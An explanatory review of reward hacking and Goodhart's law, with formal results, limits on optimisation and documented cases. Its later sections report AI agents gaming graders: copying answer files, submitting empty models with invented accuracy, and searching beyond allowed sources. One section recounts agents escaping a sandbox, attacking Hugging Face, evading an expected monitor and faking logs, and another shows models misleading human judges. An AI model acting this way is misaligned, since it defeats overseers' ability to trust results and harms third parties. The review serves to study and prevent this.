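The result is less bleak if the system chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues claimed in Theorem 2 that there is then always an unhackable measure that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and doesn't score them all the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. Two policies' visit counts always lie on one line, so a list of two shows why the condition is needed. If one policy is truly better, a measure can rank them correctly, reverse them or score them equally. The first matches the true reward's ranking, the second is hackable, and the third scores all the policies the same.

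Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the definition clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it arguably is. It counts a measure as hackable even if the only problem is that some wonderful behaviour gets a low score. As they point out, a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that the robot would get no credit for doing so. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a far weaker guarantee, which covers only a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired reward. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies that training passes through in between, but it does address a developer's main question, whether the optimised system is worse than the one they already had.

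A hackable measure will not necessarily be hacked, but a developer who uses a simplified measure still needs another safeguard, such as a restricted set of policies, a limit on optimisation, or checks before deployment.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Adding to a measure can also do harm. Designers often reward steps that usually lead to the goal, partly because a system learns faster from frequent rewards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how harmful this can be.

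Their example has three states: a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount, M. The agent must pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, and afterwards it returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time. It can also stay in the intermediate state for any length of time.

Suppose that M is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. An agent that always moves on completes a cycle in about 102 steps and earns (100 − 1)/102, or 0.97 per step. If the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 as encouragement, the same agent scores (100 + 5)/102, or 1.03 per step. An agent that stops at the intermediate state scores 5 on every step, so training favours it, but its average under the original rewards is −1, the lowest possible.

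In the example, the agent cannot revisit the goal often and can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. If either condition does not hold, a small reward for progress may do no harm.

RLHF can produce the same mistake without a designer adding anything. The standard method assumes that people compare clips by what happens in them, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues model people who judge a clip by the rewards within it plus the expected future value of its last state. They prove that the learned reward equals that future value plus a constant if the comparisons are unlimited, are between single steps from the same starting state, and link all the states. The learned reward then measures how promising people think a state is, but it is used as if it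 measured what they want. In the three-state example, the best policy for that reward again stays at the intermediate state.

A designer can check for this by asking whether it would be acceptable for the system to stay in each rewarded state forever. For example, a downloaded installer is a good sign during a driver installation, but a system that only downloads installers is useless.

### Goodhart's law

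Goodhart's law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for control purposes. People have since applied the idea far beyond economics. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers.

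Regressional Goodhart comes from an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get tall players, but probably not the best ones. The remedy, fairly simple in principle, is to treat an extreme score as partly luck and discount it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the correlation held. Between one and five hours of answering, the help desk's score is a good guide to value, but beyond five hours it is a bad one. The change is harder to anticipate because data from the ordinary range may show no sign of it.

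In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent games the measure. A policy that suppresses error messages to impress the user may be an example, although deceptive inflation can also arise without any strategy. Discounting extreme scores is a weak defence, because an adversary can make the error as large as the observer will accept.

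### When more selection helps and when it stops

Optimisation can still be a good idea despite these mechanisms. Suppose a developer generates n candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true value plus an independent error, and the value and error each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because value and error vary equally, an answer's true value is on average half its score.

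| Candidates | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, with rare wild errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With normally distributed errors, the top-scoring candidate's true value is on average lower than its score, and the gap grows with the number of candidates. But its true value also grows on average. The developer should still pick that candidate, but halve its score to estimate its true value.

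One assumption changes in the last column. One candidate in a thousand now has a wild error in its favour, so large and variable that true value has no noticeable effect on which of these candidates wins. The score column no longer applies. The chance that at least one candidate has a wild error is 1 per cent with 10 candidates and 63 per cent with 1,000, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain. Whenever a candidate with a wild error wins, its expected true value is 0, the same as for a candidate picked at random.

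Wild errors are a simple stand-in for heavy-tailed errors, which become rarer only slowly as they get larger. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of strong optimisation depends critically on this tail. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "benign" for cases where optimisation remains useful.

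These labels need some care, because they rest partly on the correlation between score and value among the top-scoring candidates. In the normal example, the winner's expected value keeps rising with further optimisation, even though that correlation falls from 0.71 across all candidates to about 0.30 in the top 1 per cent and keeps falling towards zero. Judged by the correlation, the example would count as weak and further optimisation should be useless. But a low correlation at the top means that the score is poor at ranking excellent candidates against each other, and they can all still be much better than average.

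### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the two effects combine in language models. Human approval is expensive to sample, so they used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised language models against those smaller reward models, and tracked the gold model's scores for the output.

They measured how far optimisation had moved a policy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. For each output of the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy is to produce it than the old one, then average over the new policy's outputs. They wrote d for the square root of this divergence and fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

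best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain from optimisation and β how quickly the gain erodes. Both depend on the experiment, including the size of the reward model, and each method has its own values. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks:

| Method | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
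|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β × e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

Selecting the best of n has a divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows slowly. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, figures chosen for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. It falls to zero at d = 5, or roughly 200 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit on how quickly d grows, so its users have to watch d more closely. In the benign example, 10, 100 and 10,000 candidates correspond to d = 1.18, 1.90 and 2.87. The true values are close to those numbers, as they would be with α near 1 and β at 0.

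These curves are from 2022, and Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating them. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and that the scaling laws might break down once models could manipulate a measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* cites later experiments, from 2025, in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, instructed to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the environment to register a win. A smooth curve fitted to weaker models gives little assurance about where such behaviour begins. Skalse and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which true reward rose along with the measure and then suddenly collapsed.

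### The case for a limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (October 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Nobody can write down what people want from such a system as a mathematical function, so the tail of the distribution of differences between that goal and the measure is unknowable. A thin tail is unlikely because the difference can grow along the many dimensions that the measure leaves unconstrained. Developers therefore cannot know in advance how much optimisation is too much, and should plan for the case in which further optimisation does harm. The paper adds that a capable agent under strong optimisation would tend to resist correction, so overshooting might be irreversible.

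In the benign example, where errors are normal, a developer who stops at 100 candidates instead of 10,000 gives up more than a third of the available value and avoids no harm. With wild errors, the same decision saves nearly all the available value. The argument for a limit is therefore strongest where the developer knows little about the errors and could not undo a mistake.

It is weaker where people can recognise errors once they see them. People may be able to judge individual cases even when nobody can write the goal down. A hundred random checks would miss a one-in-a-thousand error about 90 per cent of the time. Checking the winners, the candidates that score highest on the measure, is much more efficient because selection favours errors that raise the score. When each winner is chosen from 1,000 candidates, most winners have a wild error, so a handful of careful inspections would probably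 reveal the problem. These inspections don't show in advance how much optimisation is too much, but they can catch an overshoot while it is still easy to correct. They fail if the inspectors make the same errors, or if the first overshoot does lasting damage.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* also does not say where the limit should be. It acknowledges that the mathematical results it relies on cover specific families of distributions. Applying them to general-purpose AI requires judging which tails are plausible.

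### Ways to limit the pressure

The simplest limit is to stop early. Neth describes a relaxed version in which people optimise the best measure they have, stop if things get worse, and look for a better measure. They need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell because harm may be delayed or have some other cause. For an AI system, they also need to be able to switch it off. Stopping well before any visible decline loses little of the true value if the curve is flat near its peak, as Gao and colleagues' formulas imply, and gives some protection against a sudden collapse.

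A second method is to penalise a policy for diverging from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training maximises the average score minus λ times the KL divergence. In the benign example, raising the average score by m requires a divergence of at least m²/4. The penalised score is therefore highest at m = 2/λ, and half of that gain, 1/λ, is true value. A larger λ gives a smaller but still real improvement.

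*Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues, proves that the penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x². One output in a million then has an error of at least 1,000, and these errors average 2,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average score by about 20. Its divergence is only 0.08, whereas the same rise in the benign example would take 100. Larger errors allow a bigger rise at a smaller divergence. Errors of at least a million occur once in a trillion outputs and average two million, so producing them 0.01 per cent of the time raises the average score by about 200 at a divergence of 0.002. The score can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the true value hardly changes. The reward models that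 Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so the result shows the limits of what a penalty can guarantee and does not describe ordinary RLHF.

The penalty fails because it limits an average, which a policy can keep low while making a few outputs thousands of times more likely. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how much more likely each output can become. The system ranks a reference policy's outputs by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under the reference policy. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that policy, so the expected harm, however people define it, is at most 1/q times the reference policy's.

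The example with wild errors shows the trade-off:

| Fraction kept (q) | Share of choices with a wild error | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.23 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.72 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Each tenfold cut in q makes wild errors ten times as common, which is the largest increase the bound allows. Keeping 1 per cent gives the best average result in this table, but one choice in ten is then an error. If these errors were dangerous rather than just worthless, keeping 10 per cent would be better. Picking the best of n has a similar guarantee, since it makes no output more than n times as likely. Sampling from the top 1 per cent and picking the best of 100 therefore have the same cap on harm.

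To set q, a developer can divide the rate of harm in ordinary behaviour by the highest rate they would accept. If one ordinary action in 10,000 is harmful and they would accept one in 500, q should be at least 5 per cent. This requires a reference policy that is already fairly safe and an honest estimate of how often it does harm, including harm that its observers tend to miss. The bound on harm weakens quickly over a sequence of decisions. A system that keeps the top 10 per cent of actions at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The developer should instead apply q once, to whole plans, and accept that the system will never find a plan that the reference policy would not have produced.

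## How systems have exploited automated scores

A limit on optimisation protects developers from undiscovered errors in a measure. Known errors are a good guide to where others may be. In all the cases here, the scores were automated and no person judged each result. Some scores left out part of the outcome. Others were accurate only inside the test, or did not depend on where the system's answer came from.

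### Scores that left out part of the outcome

The CoastRunners boat circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race. The problem is obvious in a recording, but anyone who saw only the points would have thought the boat was an excellent racer.

Krakovna and colleagues trace the failure to reward shaping, which means giving rewards for steps towards the goal. These rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a fixed number, the potential, to every situation and rewards the agent with the change in potential as it moves. If the potential rises by 10 at each of three targets and later rewards are not discounted, a boat that passes all three gains 30 but loses the same 30 on its way back to the first, so looping earns nothing. In CoastRunners, the boat kept its points when it turned back and the targets reappeared,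 so every loop increased its score.

A robot arm in a 2017 experiment had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Picking up and placing a block is fairly difficult, and the arm instead learned to flip the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. Krakovna and colleagues write that the designers could also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The first condition alone would have ruled out the flip. It is easy to miss such a condition before seeing the robot's solution, though both seem obvious afterward.

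### Scores that held only inside the test

A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its score presumably measured how far it travelled, and the simulator let it travel that way. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is a false assumption about the environment, which the designer may never have thought to state, rather than the bug itself. In their example, the designers of a system that optimises traffic might assume without noticing that the routing software has no security holes, and a sufficiently capable system could find one.

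A stranger example comes from evolutionary computing, in which programs reproduce with random changes and researchers or the environment select among the copies. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected stories from this field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), and Dharna and colleagues wrote a sequel, *AI Finds A Way*. In one story from the 2018 paper, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. His system measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

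Copying rates stayed flat for a while, then started to rise anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped copying when they received them. So they appeared not to reproduce in the test, but reproduced quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing a single test, and about a one in a thousand chance of passing all of ten independent tests. He eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

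These programs were too simple to know they were being tested. The deletion rule removed organisms whose speed showed up in the test, so fast organisms that appeared slow in the test survived. The test results alone would have suggested that the rule worked perfectly. Ofria found the problem only because he was also measuring copying rates in the main population, where the outcome he cared about occurred.

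Dharna and colleagues' collection also includes a game-playing agent that appeared to succeed by seeking out hallucinations within the game, which sounds like a small version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Of the 26 stories, 16 are newly documented and come first-hand from the researchers involved. The collection mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the stories are largely surprises that came up during other work. But people remember and submit surprises, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened, so these examples of what can go wrong provide very little evidence of how often it does.

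### Scores that ignored where the answer came from

Language models that write code or use a computer have made this kind of exploit common. A coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, works on a task for minutes or hours. A grader then checks the final answer or runs a set of tests. An answer the agent copied from somewhere gets the same score as one it worked out.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It described models that found leaked solutions in a task's metadata and copied the grader's answers, as Gui (2026) recounts in *Coding or Cheating?*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was one of the models METR caught.

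*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* checked this finding with five models and four scenarios, one of them adapted from METR's tests. o3 exploited the scenarios by far the most, often even when told not to. OpenAI's o1-preview came second, and Claude Opus 4 exploited them less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results using a single prompt and was also one of the five models tested, so its own low rate deserves some caution.

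#### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares 13 models from four companies by giving them identical tasks and counting how often each one cheats. The four families of tasks are building a data pipeline, searching logs for the cause of a failure, speeding up a program, and reconstructing data from many files. Every task can be solved honestly. The models had 15 minutes per task, and the prompt did not mention cheating or monitoring. Each model attempted 40 task instances, plus 35 chains of up to seven tasks in which later tasks depend on the results of earlier ones.

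In one run, o3 had to search a large log for certain records. It found a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grader and copied them, so its answer was correct. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It worked out that the submission check would not open the model file, then submitted an empty file and made-up accuracy figures.

Thaman caught these exploits by recording every command and file access and applying fixed rules to the record. Thaman scored correctness separately, so a run could be both correct and an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, all borderline. There were no missed exploits among 50 unflagged runs. Fixed rules can miss new kinds of exploit, however, so the true exploit rates may be higher.

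| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Exploit rate (%) | Exploit rate on harder versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
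| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair in the table because they share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3's exploit rate was 0.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6), and R1-Zero's was 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). The gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points in every task family.

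Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but avoids calling it an experiment on reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero got more reinforcement learning than the other model in the pair and also skipped the fine-tuning on examples, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning taught it to take shortcuts or fine-tuning would have suppressed shortcuts that it would take anyway. Thaman also notes that within each company, the model that relies more on reinforcement learning for reasoning has the higher rate. For Anthropic, though, the comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the drop could just as well be an improvement over time.

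Exploit rates also jumped when chains reached five tasks. In every family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the model can't access, such as hidden data. Before that, a model can test whether its work will pass. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when it can't. The rise levelled off at six and seven tasks, which fits this explanation better than one based only on longer chains being more work.

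#### Hard problems that no benchmark had used

A model may have seen a published benchmark, or its flaws, during training, which weakens the benchmark as evidence. Gui tested nine models on 20 tasks from a private collection, with three runs each. The tasks ask for fixes or additions to three large open-source projects, which are Linux, the video software FFmpeg, and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers. Gui discovered the cheating by chance while building training tasks and reading models' attempts at the hard ones.

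Tasks like these are scored by whether the agent's fix passes hidden tests, but the agent is meant to work out the fix itself. The projects are public and someone has already fixed each bug, so a carelessly made copy of a project may contain the fix. Gui removed these fixes, blocked the network and made the files read-only. Since this left no answer to find, the study counts attempts to obtain one rather than successes.

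Some models tried to find an existing solution in 18 of the 20 tasks. Models usually began by working honestly, but when they got stuck, some searched the project's history for a later version. Some then looked through the history's internal storage, and then through the rest of the machine. The other two tasks, correcting a malformed email address and adding a file-type label, were easy. On one hard Linux bug, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the original copy. After several fruitless searches, which would not have been visible in its final answer, it went back to its own plan.

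Gui defines cheating broadly. The most severe category covers any search outside the project, including listing the software installed on the machine, which programmers do all the time. In one FFmpeg task about a build failure, every model looked at the installed packages, and Gui concedes that they had good reason to. The instructions Gui describes also don't forbid looking for an existing fix, which an employer might welcome. In other work that Gui cites, naming the forbidden sources in the prompt reduced the behaviour, so unclear instructions may cause at least some of it.

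Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui reports separately as a baseline, had no flags except on the build-failure task. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem people reported in earlier ones, but 57 clean runs seem too few to support that. A model that made an attempt in 3 per cent of runs would still have about an 18 per cent chance of making none in 57.

Gui believes that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. The study does not test this, because it compares finished models, not training methods. The best evidence for it comes from OpenAI, which reviewed its own training runs after a much more serious incident.

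### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent passes a task by retrieving a flag, a piece of data that serves as proof of the attack. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, in environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and each other.

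The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

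Many of the agents had impossible tasks. It can be hard to tell whether a vulnerability is exploitable, and the benchmark included some that were not. OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898, about 22 per cent, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without carrying out the attack. METR understands that this would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows that they expected a second check, in which a model would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, but the agents spent days trying to evade one, and this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

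METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution, so a stolen solution would have been little use to them. OpenAI's report describes the same events more simply, as agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Hiding the answers better would help prevent a repeat if OpenAI's account is right, but would help much less if METR's is.

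METR's reading is based on more detail, but it also has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and METR describes these agents as often unreliable. The investigators could not question the main model or run new experiments on it. Motives inferred from written reasoning are also uncertain in general.

The evaluation's score played no part in the discovery. A monitoring tool at OpenAI had raised an alert about network activity on 27 June, during an earlier ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and connected that activity to the intrusion on 20 July.

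Records of what an agent did also need some care as evidence, because agents can alter them. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had replaced the real output of a command with a fake one, though all the replacements it saw were small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that altered outputs appeared in the transcripts it was given.

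OpenAI's review of the training behind the incident supports part of Gui's explanation. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model, and mostly involved finding answers on public websites or in version history. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Searching outside the permitted environment also increased during one run. Faults in the setup made some of those tasks impossible to complete as intended, so training sometimes rewarded the only approach that worked.

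### Do more capable models exploit more?

There is good reason to expect more capable systems to exploit scores more often, since they can find loopholes that weaker ones would miss. OpenAI's models in Thaman's benchmark fit this expectation fairly well. GPT-4o solved 79.5 per cent of tasks and exploited 0.9 per cent of the time, while o3 solved 87.9 per cent and exploited 11.8 per cent. The rise in cheating during OpenAI's training runs also fits, but it does not show that capability is the cause, because training that makes a model more capable may also reward it for particular exploits, as with the copied library.

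The exploit rate of Anthropic's models rose from 0.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the share of tasks solved rose from 82.0 to 84.0 to 86.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, the most successful model in the table, also had a rate of zero. The correlation between tasks solved and exploit rate is only about 0.26 across all 13 models, but about 0.61 without the two Claude 4.5 models. Thirteen models are too few to settle whether more capable models exploit tasks more, and tasks solved is an imperfect measure of capability here because it includes correct answers that a model copied. Still, the two zeros show that a model can be among the best at these tasks without exploiting them.

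Thaman measured a cheating rate of zero for the Claude 4.5 models, but the confidence intervals allow a true rate of up to 1.3 per cent. On harder versions of the tasks, which take more work to complete honestly but offer the same opportunities to cheat, their measured rates were 1.2 and 1.8 per cent. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, but the rate rose for all 13 models, which is very unlikely to be chance.

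Thaman's explanation is that models exploit a task when the shortcut is simpler than the honest solution. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones. If that is right, greater capability makes shortcuts easier to find but also makes honest work easier to finish, so the exploit rate on a fixed set of tasks could well fall as models improve. But people give better models harder tasks, and ExploitGym is an extreme case, with tasks that no model had ever solved.

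Newer models still cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. CyberScoop lists the five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests as GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. All five attempted to cheat, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. Anthropic's models had a clean or nearly clean record in two other studies, but not in this one.

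These results don't contradict each other, because each rate describes a model on particular tasks under particular conditions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1 per cent, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 13.9 per cent in Thaman's benchmark. These rates don't show that the two models are about equally prone to cheating, because the tests were different. AISI's tasks involved attacking simulated computer systems, with explicit rules about what was allowed, whereas Thaman's were ordinary data and programming work with no such rules in the prompt.

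What researchers count matters as much as the tasks. Take the ten tasks in Gui's study that come from FFmpeg and LLVM, on which eight models had three runs each:

| Unit | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which any model made an attempt | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Pairs of one model and one task | 43 of 80 | 54% |
| Single runs | Between 43 and 129 of 240 | 18% to 54% |

All three rows describe the same behaviour. The last row gives a range because Gui reports what each model did on a task across its three runs, but not how many of those runs showed it.

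Some studies measure cheating only among successful runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that, in this study, 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. This is the right measure for judging how far to trust a high score, but it is a poor guide to how often models cheat, because cheating makes success more likely. For example, if honest runs succeeded 10 per cent of the time and cheating runs 50 per cent, a figure of 16 per cent would mean that models cheated in fewer than 4 per cent of all runs.

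The test environment can change the exploit rate more than the choice of model does. Thaman reduced the same models' average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent by protecting the grader's files and tightening its checks, with almost no loss in tasks solved. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's products. An average across benchmarks would mix the effects of the environment with those of the model. A developer choosing between two models needs to run both on the same tasks, with the same tools and prompt, and preferably on tasks as hard as those the models will face in use.

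## How human judges, and models trained on their judgements, have been misled

Human approval, like a program's score, is a measure that can rise without any improvement in the work. It is still natural to want people to do the scoring, because a person watching the boat circle its lagoon would have seen the problem at once.

Suppose that a share c of a model's answers is correct, and that a judge accepts a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Then

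approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

If half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, approval is 55 per cent. To reach 65 per cent through accuracy alone, the model would have to get 83 per cent of its answers right. It could also reach 65 per cent with half its answers still wrong, by making those convincing enough that the judge accepts 60 per cent of them.

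Each extra point of correctness adds only t − f points of approval, which is 0.3 here. If a judge can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, t equals f and correctness adds nothing, but persuasiveness still raises approval. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about this kind of training, describes the result as adverse selection. Training discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so misrepresentation that began by accident can become steadily more sophisticated.

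### An experiment with judges short of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the other, it wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading task they ran RLHF twice, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and once with a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This was fairly close to how the judges worked. In a pilot, the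 judges had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
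|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed. If it stayed exactly level, the first two rows imply that nearly all of the extra approval in programming went to wrong programs, and more than 8 of the 9.4 points in the middle column went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, the judges approved fewer correct answers than before, and their error rate of 58.5 per cent was worse than the 50 per cent expected from chance.

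After RLHF, the error rate rose for between 71 and 90 per cent of judges, depending on the setup, so a few gullible judges do not explain the increase. The judges did not make less effort either. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it kept to one position and supported it with invented or selectively quoted evidence that the judges found more convincing. The programs became harder to follow, so the judges relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One program passed all four of a judge's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what people would test. A simpler explanation is that the training rewarded programs that passed easy tests,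 which are the kind people write in ten minutes.

#### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the reading experiment. They were trying to build on the original code when they noticed that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

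The training software had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the short and full versions, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage. They could score how plausible an argument sounded but had almost no way to check whether it was true, so t was close to f and being correct added almost nothing to the reward.

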